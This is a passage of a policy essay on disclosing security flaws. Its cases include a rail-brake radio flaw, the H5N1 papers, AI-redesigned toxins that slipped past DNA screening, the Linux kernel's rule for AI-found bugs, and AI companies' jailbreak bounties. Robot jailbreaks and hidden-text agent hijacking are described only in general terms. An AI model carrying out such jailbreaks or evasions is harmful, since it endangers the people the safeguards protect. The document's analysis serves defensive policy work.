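It's less clear that earlier publication would have helped. Reuter's talk was a full technical disclosure, and Smith says the AAR took no action afterwards. The association chose its new protocol while CISA was pressing it about the flaw, but Ondas promotes the change mainly as a way to run longer trains, so security may not have been the deciding reason. Congress has not treated the matter as urgent either. Ten months after the advisory, Nehls (2026) proposed in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* that a rail safety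 committee examine the radio link between the two devices. His text includes specific questions about whether the emergency signal gets through, but none about whether the receiver should check who sent it.

#### How hard the attack would be

CISA and Smith disagree about how hard the attack would be to carry out. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Smith says the hardware costs less than $500 and works from a long distance. He told 404 Media that everything needed to build the attack was already online and that AI "could even build it for you."

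Later evidence favors Smith's view of how much knowledge an attacker needs. In August 2026 CISA and its partner agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers from public information, and that this dramatically reduces the expertise and time they need. Butera's point about location still holds, because an attacker has to be within radio range of the train. Stopping one train is therefore much easier than shutting down the national network, though Smith considers that possible too.

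### What CISA now publishes

Each of CISA's industrial advisories lists the affected products, the type of flaw, its possible consequences, a severity score and what operators can do. The train-brake advisory explains how the attack works in one or two sentences and includes no proof of concept. Readers get the first two of the five levels of detail and a little of the third, much as they did under CERT/CC's policy of 2000.

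The format protects operators only if they can act on the advice. CISA advises railways to keep control systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls and use secure connections for remote access. These precautions are sensible in general, but they don't stop a false radio signal from reaching the end of a train. CISA refers owners of Siemens devices to the company's bulletin, where Siemens says it can't offer specific countermeasures and refers them back to CISA. If ICS-CERT, the DHS team that handled Smith's report before CISA existed, had published the same advisory in 2012, the advisory would have given little help to attackers or operators.

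Publication did produce a better list of the affected equipment. Within ten weeks, CISA had removed Hitachi from the list of makers, added DPS Electronics, and named specific models from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS. Thirteen years of private discussion had not settled which companies' products had the flaw. Operators need that information to plan replacements, and coordinators need it to decide whom to warn.

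In May 2025, CISA announced that it would stop posting standard updates on its alerts page and send them by email and social media instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Reverses Decision on Cybersecurity Advisory Changes* reports that the agency put the plan on hold after security professionals objected.

CISA has continued to publish industrial advisories through 2026. JVN's *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026), from Japan's public database of flaws, lists five new advisories and one update from one day in November. In March CISA (2026) updated its advisory on WHILL electric wheelchairs, which someone within Bluetooth range could take over and drive. In August CISA (2026) published an advisory on a data link that pilots and air traffic controllers use to exchange messages. The weakness is again in a shared protocol.

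The bigger change in 2026 is how quickly CISA expects organisations to react. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA issued a directive on security updates on 10 June, partly because AI has increased the number of known flaws and shortened the time before attackers exploit them. CyberScoop reports that federal agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four of the directive's criteria. The directive binds only those agencies, but CISA encourages everyone else to adopt similar rules.

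Few plants could keep to that schedule. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), the consultant Patrick Miller argues that operators of industrial equipment have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move and should focus on taking their machines off the open internet. He cites a count of 134,000 industrial systems that anyone can reach online. Miller's firm sells this kind of advice, but the five agencies' warning about Siemens controllers supports him. The attackers it describes were looking for exposed machines with known flaws or default passwords, so operators could have shut them out without learning any new exploit details.

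That warning also contains far more technical information than an ordinary industrial advisory, including signs of an intrusion that plant staff can search for. Since the attackers already had the methods, withholding them would mainly have hurt the defenders. Isolation also has limits, because although a factory can disconnect a controller from the internet and keep using it, a train has to receive its braking signal, and a robot that takes spoken orders has to process speech from the people around it.

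## The case for releasing dangerous details only to vetted people

The train-brake flaw will eventually go away because the railways can replace the equipment, but some biological knowledge stays dangerous indefinitely. If someone publishes a way to make a flu virus spread more easily, there is no quick way to protect people, since a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone who needs it. Nobody can take the method back from people who have copied it. This is a central worry about dual-use research, which can be used for both protection and harm, and it has led some biologists to conclude that certain methods should never be fully public.

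Proponents of vetted access want a custodian to release sensitive details only to applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked. They don't want to suppress dangerous methods entirely, since scientists who track outbreaks or build defences may need them. Vetted access restricts who can see the details, possibly permanently, whereas coordinated disclosure keeps them secret for a limited time.

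### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Before these experiments, scientists were not sure the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

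Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The public would have received the first two of the five levels of detail and almost none of the third.

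The board's recommendation was unanimous, and its members called it unprecedented in the life sciences in an explanation reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They argued that the basic result was enough to alert the world to the threat, while the details could help a person, an organisation or a government to make a similar virus. The recommendation was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals delayed publication because of it. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days.

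Along with redaction, the US government promised a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need, such as laboratories that monitor new flu strains. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss, among other things, whether such a system could work. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and concluded that nobody could set one up in time. There was no agreement on who would run it, who would qualify, or how to keep the details confidential once many groups in different countries had them. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because both laboratories had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

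The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers, along with unpublished data and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They expected the details to help with surveillance, and feared that withholding them would damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The minority thought Fouchier's modified virus appeared to be as deadly as the original and that someone could misuse his data directly. They also doubted that surveillance systems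 were good enough to benefit soon. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers were published by the end of June.

The majority reversed its position on these two papers but still supported withholding dangerous details in principle. It said that Fouchier should still leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both deadly and airborne. Its general test was to publish unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm in the near term, or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. All the members, including the six dissenters, asked for a system of controlled access. Without one, the board could only choose between releasing the details to everyone and withholding them from almost everyone.

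### A flaw in DNA screening

The next important case is the Paraphrase Project, which began in October 2023 and borrowed its methods from software security. Companies that make DNA to order check each request for sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. Their software has mostly relied on similarity to known sequences. Researchers in the project used freely available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences did not closely resemble known ones, though the proteins might still work. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) described the project after two years of private work.

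Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin, then asked two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. As many as 100% got through, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, told The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* that the program caught almost none of the 10,000 variants he gave it. Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory, so it isn't known how many would have been poisonous.

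A White House biosecurity official who saw the first report at a workshop advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a group modelled on a computer emergency response team. The group had to decide whom it could safely tell, and reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. Beal explained in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that there was no point in trying to keep the details from such people.

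Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening programs had a first patch within a week or two. But a patch made for ricin might miss other toxins, so the team extended the test to 62 controlled toxins and ten viral proteins. The test covered about 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. In July 2024, after about ten months of confidential work, the team told the members of an international consortium of DNA companies about the weakness and where to get the updated software.

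Before the patches, results differed widely between programs, and some flagged almost none of the variants most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an average detection rate of 97% for those variants after the patches. The team therefore went public while the filter still missed about 3%, which is a useful precedent for partial fixes to robots. But DNA companies also check who their customers are, so someone who keeps ordering variants until one gets through may attract attention, while someone who keeps talking to a robot may not.

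The patches have held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could evade four of the patched programs by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two detected the pieces reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both function and evade patched screening. Better design tools could change that, and software that looks for similarity would then stop working. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like such a study every six months.

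### Two weeks to patch, nearly two years to publish

Wittmann says the team spent 18 months to two years working out what to publish and how. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full openness so that others could build defences, and some wanted the details kept secret. A preprint in December 2024 left out a good deal. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the team's first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had been trying to prevent the wrong people from replicating it.

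The solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, explained how the team chose what to hold back. For each item, they asked what a malicious person could do with it, and whether publishing it would make that easier than it already was. This comparison let them put much of the missing information back into the paper. They divided the rest into three tiers of increasing risk:

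- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged
- the code that generates and tests the sequences

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants then sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian says that most people from a recognisable institution, or with a good explanation for not having one, should be able to get access if they have a reason to use the data. The committee gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can challenge.

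IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund this permanently. Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement.

These rules settle many of the questions that the Geneva meeting could not, including who decides and who qualifies. The task was also easier than in 2012, because the companies that most needed the information already had the patch, so a slow decision by the committee would mainly delay further research. In 2012, laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might have needed the details at once. Once IBBIS has sent out a file, it still has to rely on signed promises. None of the accounts gives the number of applicants, refusals or leaks, so there is little evidence yet about how well the vetting works.

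### Controlling the tool as well as the data

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a similar proposal for AI tools used in biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides these tools into four levels of risk. The lowest level includes a model that predicts whether proteins will interact. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on how different variants behave.

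The checks also depend on what the user receives. Someone who downloads a complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. With an application programming interface (API), users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can watch for suspicious use and cut people off, so the proposal allows lighter checks for API users.

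| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

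At the lightest level of checking, the developer confirms a user's email address or phone number and their link to a relevant institution. If users must give a reason for wanting access, the developer might hold a video call or ask for government identification, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. If the access is for a specific project, the developer might also examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

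Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such checks often favour people at rich, established institutions over newer organisations and researchers in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria and report one expert's advice to have a person judge the answers. Small laboratories with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even the simple checks.

Academic promotion can also discourage managed release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees reward openly released code and models. Most would give little credit for a managed release, which also costs money to maintain. Yassif, writing for NTI, says the organisation will next define the risk tiers more clearly and work on a platform to demonstrate the idea.

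Vetting doesn't always reduce access, because an API can help researchers who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access partly to bring together American biological data that is now stored separately.

### Who checks the checkers

Microsoft led the study and paid for the endowment, and the technical lead of IBBIS co-wrote the paper. IBBIS therefore has a stake in the findings, which makes it awkward that it also runs the process for deciding who can test them. Nothing suggests that it has turned away a critic, and the expert committee and written reasons are real safeguards, but a right of appeal to someone outside IBBIS would be a better one.

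If a government controlled access to the details, other countries might see it as holding back information that could protect their people. The NSABB majority worried about this in 2012 with regard to the United States. Health officials in a country with H5N1 outbreaks would have had to apply to a foreign government for details of a virus circulating in their own country.

Results are harder to reproduce under either kind of custodian, though easier than under plain redaction. Approved researchers can rerun the Paraphrase analysis, but everyone else has to take some of it on trust. Carter and Butchello advise custodians to accept peer review and replication as reasons for access whenever possible. That seems like the minimum, because a custodian that admitted only people building defences would shut out those most likely to find mistakes.

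### When one person publishes anyway

Vetted access also fails if one person who knows the details decides to publish them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is likely to happen too often even if everyone means well.

Suppose five groups independently discover a dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If any of them can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 groups, it is 88%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. In the case of publishing, the most optimistic group makes the decision.

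Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. Groups could follow it by voting, talking to one another before acting, or deferring to the others' judgement. If the five groups took a majority vote, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall below 1%. That figure assumes their mistakes are unrelated, but people who have read the same reports will often make the same mistake.

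Conformity can also go too far. If any of the five groups can veto publication and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block beneficial publications 41% of the time. Requiring unanimity in the H5N1 vote would have blocked Fouchier's paper. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the whole idea and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

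A non-disclosure agreement reduces the danger from people whom the custodian has admitted, but not from people who make the same discovery on their own. Two laboratories made H5N1 airborne at about the same time, and the Paraphrase team thought that a well-equipped expert could repeat its first experiment within hours. In cases like these, vetted access mainly keeps the details from people who could not have worked them out themselves, which may still be worthwhile because it excludes most people.

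### What would work for robots

The argument for permanent secrecy is weaker for robots than for viruses. Robot makers can patch some flaws completely and make other attacks less likely to succeed, so a secret prompt should become less dangerous over time. A custodian could review each item after a major update and release it once the attack no longer worked on most machines in use. The likely harm is also smaller. A flaw that lets someone drive one robot into a bystander is serious, but it is hard to argue that no benefit could justify publishing it. A flaw that gives control of a whole fleet is closer to the cases that worried the biologists.

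The three IBBIS tiers translate quite well to robot jailbreaks. A collection of jailbreak prompts corresponds to the redesigned sequences, and becomes more dangerous with a record of which robots obeyed which prompt. The program that finds new prompts corresponds to the code. Someone who finds an attack could publish the type of weakness and the success rates, and leave the rest with a custodian. Some AI companies already keep biological-weapon jailbreaks private through bug bounties. In those programs the company that owns the model controls the information, whereas IBBIS also holds details about other companies' products.

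Vetting would achieve little for RoboPAIR or for attacks that use printed signs, because a general description of either attack is almost enough to carry it out. Vetting makes more sense for attacks that took months to develop, such as one that uses a chain of flaws to get from a robot's radio to its motors.

NTI distinguishes between downloading a model and using it through an API. Similarly, a custodian could keep the attack prompts on its own computers and let a robot maker test a product against them. The maker would learn how often the attack succeeded without receiving a list of prompts that an employee could leak. The engineers fixing the product would probably still need a few examples to find out why its safeguards had failed.

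## The case for treating machine-found flaws as already public

Embargoes and vetted access lose much of their value once outsiders can work out the details themselves. In spring 2026, several maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, concluded that outsiders could already do this for flaws found with AI. They argued that a tool that finds a flaw for one person will find the same flaw for the next person who asks. If that person is an attacker, the embargo mainly delays the defence.

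### The discussion on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley coordinates security reports for OpenStack, a large open-source cloud platform. On 28 April 2026, he posted a question to the public mailing list oss-security, titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using large language models (LLMs), and was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find the reported flaws and to stop handling them under embargo.

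One of his worries was leakage. Companies that run AI services may train their models on what users type, so a developer who asks a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw could expose it to other users. Colleagues told him that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, much longer than OpenStack's 90-day maximum embargo, and that some business licences promise to keep customers' data separate. If they are right, leakage through training is a small risk for now.

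Others can discover the same flaw without a leak. Bachmeyer (2026), replying in the same thread, called this parallel discovery the biggest risk and wanted maintainers to consider such flaws "already publicly known". In May he argued that keeping a flaw private takes effort and can delay a patch, which is worthwhile only if secrecy keeps attackers out. A maintainer can't know whether it does, because someone else may have run a similar tool and kept quiet about the results. He concluded that maintainers should refuse the embargo and fix the flaw in public, where the work goes faster.

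OpenStack was already having some of these problems. The volume of private reports led to accidents that broke embargoes early, and overworked developers were using public AI services to write fixes for flaws still under embargo. If the flaws were handled in public, many more people could help. Even so, Stanley resolved only to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), had gone further, writing that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers wait (Tarreau, 2026). He had begun releasing fixes immediately, after removing unneeded details from their public notes. He also doubted that a model's strength mattered much, since a determined attacker can run a small model several times.

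A case from that August fits his view. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes receiving a private report of a flaw that someone had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable in a web library he maintains. When he asked Fable to look for related problems, it refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several. His agent then wrote a working exploit in under a minute. However, he knew roughly where to look, which a stranger would not have known during an embargo.

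### How often finders collide

Other maintainers had evidence that people were independently finding the same flaws. Lang (2026), from Red Hat's cryptography team, saw several groups using LLMs report the same flaw within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as Greg KH (2026), saw this happen within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The only estimate of how often it happens comes from Samba, a program for sharing files between different kinds of computer. Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. The invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways, which suggests that the tools were finding the same real flaws rather than repeating a common mistake.

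These are impressions from busy people, not published counts. The true rate of rediscovery at Samba may be higher than a third because some finders never report, but the figure doesn't show whether any finder was an attacker. If about two thirds of Samba's valid bugs had only one reporter, the evidence doesn't support calling all of them public.

ROI AI (2026), an account that had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports of LLM-found flaws, thought people were exaggerating the problem, because nobody had called any of its reports a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects now discard bad AI reports without answering, so getting no reply is weak evidence. ROI AI also saw duplicates as a useful sign of which flaws to fix first, while Bachmeyer thought they might be a reason to drop an embargo that had already begun.

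### The kernel's rule

On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel's development, proposed making every AI-found security bug public. He argued that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools isn't secret, and that hiding it only makes it harder to deal with. Tarreau, in *Documentation* (2026), called this "only 99.9% true". Kernel developers had recently received up to three reports of the same issue within two days, but he knew from his own work that finding a bug also depended on luck and skill with the tool. He wanted an exception for finders who were fairly confident that nobody had repeated their work, but admitted that this would be difficult because most reporters thought they had done something exceptional.

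Greg KH agreed with Torvalds but did not want full reproducers in public. By 17 May the project had adopted a rule along these lines. In a release announcement quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026), Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He said people were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. Duplicate reports that arrive after a fix waste effort, but they don't show that anyone else knew of the bug while it was secret.

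Under the rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public", even if they have good reason to believe nobody else knows about it. The rule leaves out Tarreau's exception. The finder must not post the reproducer, but should mention that one exists, and maintainers may ask for it privately. Someone who finds an urgent security bug without AI still reports it privately.

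The kernel's developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. For a private bug, they may hold a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if the reporter or an affected party asks. Treating machine-found bugs as public therefore removes both the secrecy before a fix is ready and the delay in releasing it.

| Level of detail | What happens to it when AI helped find the bug |
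|---|---|
| 1. That a flaw exists | Public at once |
| 2. Its type | Public at once |
| 3. The method | Largely public: the affected versions, what goes wrong and under which conditions, and preferably the place in the code and a proposed fix |
| 4. The reproducer | Private, for maintainers who ask |
| 5. The harmful output | No close equivalent; the finder states what power an attacker gains, without speculating about further consequences |

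One passage in the document makes this less clear by telling AI assistants to address the patch to the maintainers and a public list, but the report and reproducer only to the maintainers. A finder who followed it literally would publish the fix and keep the explanation private. But the document elsewhere assumes that the report will go to a public list, so the table probably reflects what the kernel team wants.

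Unlike CERT/CC's 45-day policy, the kernel's rule gives the maker no time to work on a fix before the flaw is made public. It withholds only the reproducer, which attackers may soon be able to get anyway. According to the documentation, AI tools can often produce reproducers, and finders who use these tools must get one and test it. An attacker with a similar tool could produce and test one from the public description. Withholding the reproducer should still stop people who want to copy an attack without doing any work, and it puts almost no burden on the maintainers.

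### Copy Fail

As Stanley's thread was starting, a serious Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) became public. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer take complete control of the machine. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw with help from an AI tool, Xint Code. Xint, the team behind the tool, credits Lee with the initial idea of where to look. The tool then searched the kernel's whole cryptography section in about an hour.

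Most of these dates come from UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The finders report the flaw to the kernel's security team |
| 1 April | Kernel developers add a fix to the main version of the code |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a CVE identifier |
| 25 April | The kernel project gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 |
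| 29 April | The finders publish the flaw, and a working exploit is public within a day |
| 30 April | Attacks are under way, according to reports that UCLA cites |

Most Linux users get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to copy each fix into its own packages. CERT-EU, the European Union's security team, reported in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel by 30 April, 29 days after the fix was made. Xint says it held the exploit for a month while distributions prepared patches, and that the major ones were out when it published. CERT-EU's advisory contradicts this, and the distributions seem to have had no specific warning that they needed to prepare patches.

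*Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes Brian Pak of Xint, who said that they had given the kernel's security team a fully working exploit and only later learned that such details don't automatically reach the distributions. The distributions could see the severity score, but a 7.8 did not stand out. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Solar Designer (2026) counted 168 flaws that the kernel project had scored on that same Saturday, with results from 7.1 to 9.8. Greg KH answered that the people who assign CVE numbers couldn't have known an exploit was imminent, because nobody has to tell them. James found this unconvincing, since a message on a public kernel list had hinted at the problem as early as 27 March.

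The finders could also have warned the distributions through the linux-distros list. Solar Designer didn't blame them, because the kernel team and his list start their embargoes at different points, which makes it hard to work with both. For the same reason, the security company Qualys had said in March it would stop using the list for kernel flaws, although it found the advance warning clearly beneficial. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to send such warnings directly, about a week before publication.

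CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 1 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *CVE-2026-31431*). CERT/CC's records show that it notified the distributions on 6 May, a week after the exploit came out.

Supporters of immediate publication can argue that a public report on 23 March would have given the distributions 37 days' notice. It would have given attackers the same 37 days. But the actual handling also exposed the flaw to attackers, who could study the fix from 1 April, while the distributions had no reason to pick it out from hundreds of others. Such gaps are getting more dangerous. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) reports that searching for fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from its released versions used to be very hard and is now very easy.

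Tarreau's habit of trimming the notes on his fixes could make this problem worse. Yves-Alexis Perez objected on oss-security that the trimming also hides security fixes from the people who have to pass them on. Greg KH replied that a new EU law would require projects to report their security fixes, so distributions could follow those reports instead. He acknowledged that the requirement was still 18 months away.

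### What the critics say

In *Documentation*, Joshua Peisach (2026) accepted that anyone could in theory find a bug that AI has found, but said it remains "a needle in a haystack" that somebody still has to look for. He argued that immediate disclosure brings the bug to the attention of a much larger audience. He gave the example of Dirty Frag, another kernel flaw, which became public with its own website before it had a patch or a CVE number. He asked whether the kernel could at least make the change temporary, since a codebase contains only a finite number of bugs.

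Madhavapeddy's experience supports Peisach here, though he draws the opposite conclusion. About ten minutes after he posted his fix publicly, his website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw. He takes this as a sign that embargoes no longer protect anyone, but publishing the fix probably prompted the probes. He also cites a test by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 flaws when it had the public description of each, and 7% when it didn't. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would surely do better without the descriptions. Still, the descriptions made a large difference, and the kernel's rule publishes a description on the first day.

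Lucas Holt, who works on a small free operating system called MidnightBSD, objected on behalf of projects like his. Holt (2026) pointed out that people are more likely to scan large, popular projects, and that an LLM's ability to find a flaw "doesn't mean they are actually looking". A volunteer with a day job can't patch anything during working hours, and then needs time for testing and several more hours for the release. Holt asked for a few days rather than 90, and for finders who go public to include a possible patch. Stanley agreed, and said he had been thinking of large projects. The duplicate reports in the thread all came from large projects, so they are poor evidence about small ones.

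Bagnall, who supplied the Samba figure, also argued on the other side that because LLMs make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, it matters more that everyone can patch at the same moment. Madhavapeddy's article gives the example of marimo, a programming tool that attackers first tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory, with no public proof of concept. Bagnall's point supports coordinating the release of fixes even if the flaw itself is no secret, which is roughly what the distributions needed with Copy Fail. He thought that much depended on how people install updates. Some programs update themselves overnight, while some of his colleagues seem to spend much of their time planning OpenStack upgrades.

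Treating flaws as already public could also discourage finders from reporting them. ROI AI was disappointed when OpenStack made one of its serious findings public, and said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. Finders who feel this way might stop looking, or publish everything themselves.

### Short embargoes continue

Tarreau's "death of embargoes" has not happened. Openwall's statistics for linux-distros list 139 embargoed reports in 2026 up to October, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. Several large companies have also kept to private reporting. In October OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which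 GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects. Checking findings first spares maintainers much of the volume of reports that pushed the kernel towards its rule, but it doesn't reduce the chance that an attacker has already found the same flaw.

The kernel's rule also relies on conditions that most robots don't meet. Kernel developers can often merge a fix within days, and a public report lets outsiders help write it. A robot maker's firmware is usually closed, so few readers of a public report could help fix the flaw. The duplicate data are also weak evidence about such code, because fewer people can search it.

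Jailbreaks are closer to kernel bugs in one respect, because programs like RoboPAIR let many people run the same search against the same model. But the rule protects users by withholding the reproducer, and a reader may be able to reconstruct a jailbreak prompt from a good description. Anyone applying the rule to a robot would have to either keep most of the method private too or publish an attack that the maker might need months to block.

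## How AI companies handle reported jailbreaks, and what outside researchers object to

The companies that run large AI models have no common rule for jailbreaks, unlike the Linux kernel's developers, who wrote one public rule for everyone who finds a bug with AI. Each company decides which jailbreaks it wants to hear about, whether to pay for them and what the finder may say afterwards.

In August 2024, Anthropic invited experienced researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in return for a reward. At the time, no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

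### What each company offers

Anthropic treats jailbreaks differently depending on their subject. It pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets its model to answer a set list of dangerous biological questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay comparing several companies' programmes. Only people Anthropic has accepted or invited can take part, and they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes terms that forbid participants to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

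In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without an NDA. People who find a jailbreak may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

Researchers can report any other jailbreak, including one for a robot, by emailing an address that Anthropic gives in the rules of its ordinary security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. In those rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and not to sue people who comply. It also supports their right to publish and to report similar flaws to other companies. It isn't clear whether someone who emails a jailbreak gets the same protection.

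OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional flaw in its software (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). It pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, twice the earlier amount. The biology programme was a temporary contest until July, when OpenAI made it permanent (OpenAI, 2026), but participants still have to apply and sign an NDA. In the previous round, the NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

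OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty comes closer to covering physical attacks. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks one of its agents, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of other agent actions that could plausibly cause material harm, but it excludes jailbreaks. Another company's robot might not qualify even if it runs on an OpenAI model, because the programme is for OpenAI's own products. The threshold is also high for machines that move, since a robot that obeys a stranger's sign one time in four is still dangerous. The printed notes that Samarakoon and colleagues tested worked well under half the time.

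Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks on its AI products, such as one that changes a victim's account or data. It excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them through the products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google is otherwise willing to pay for AI bug reports. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes one AI hacking event in Tokyo that led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards.

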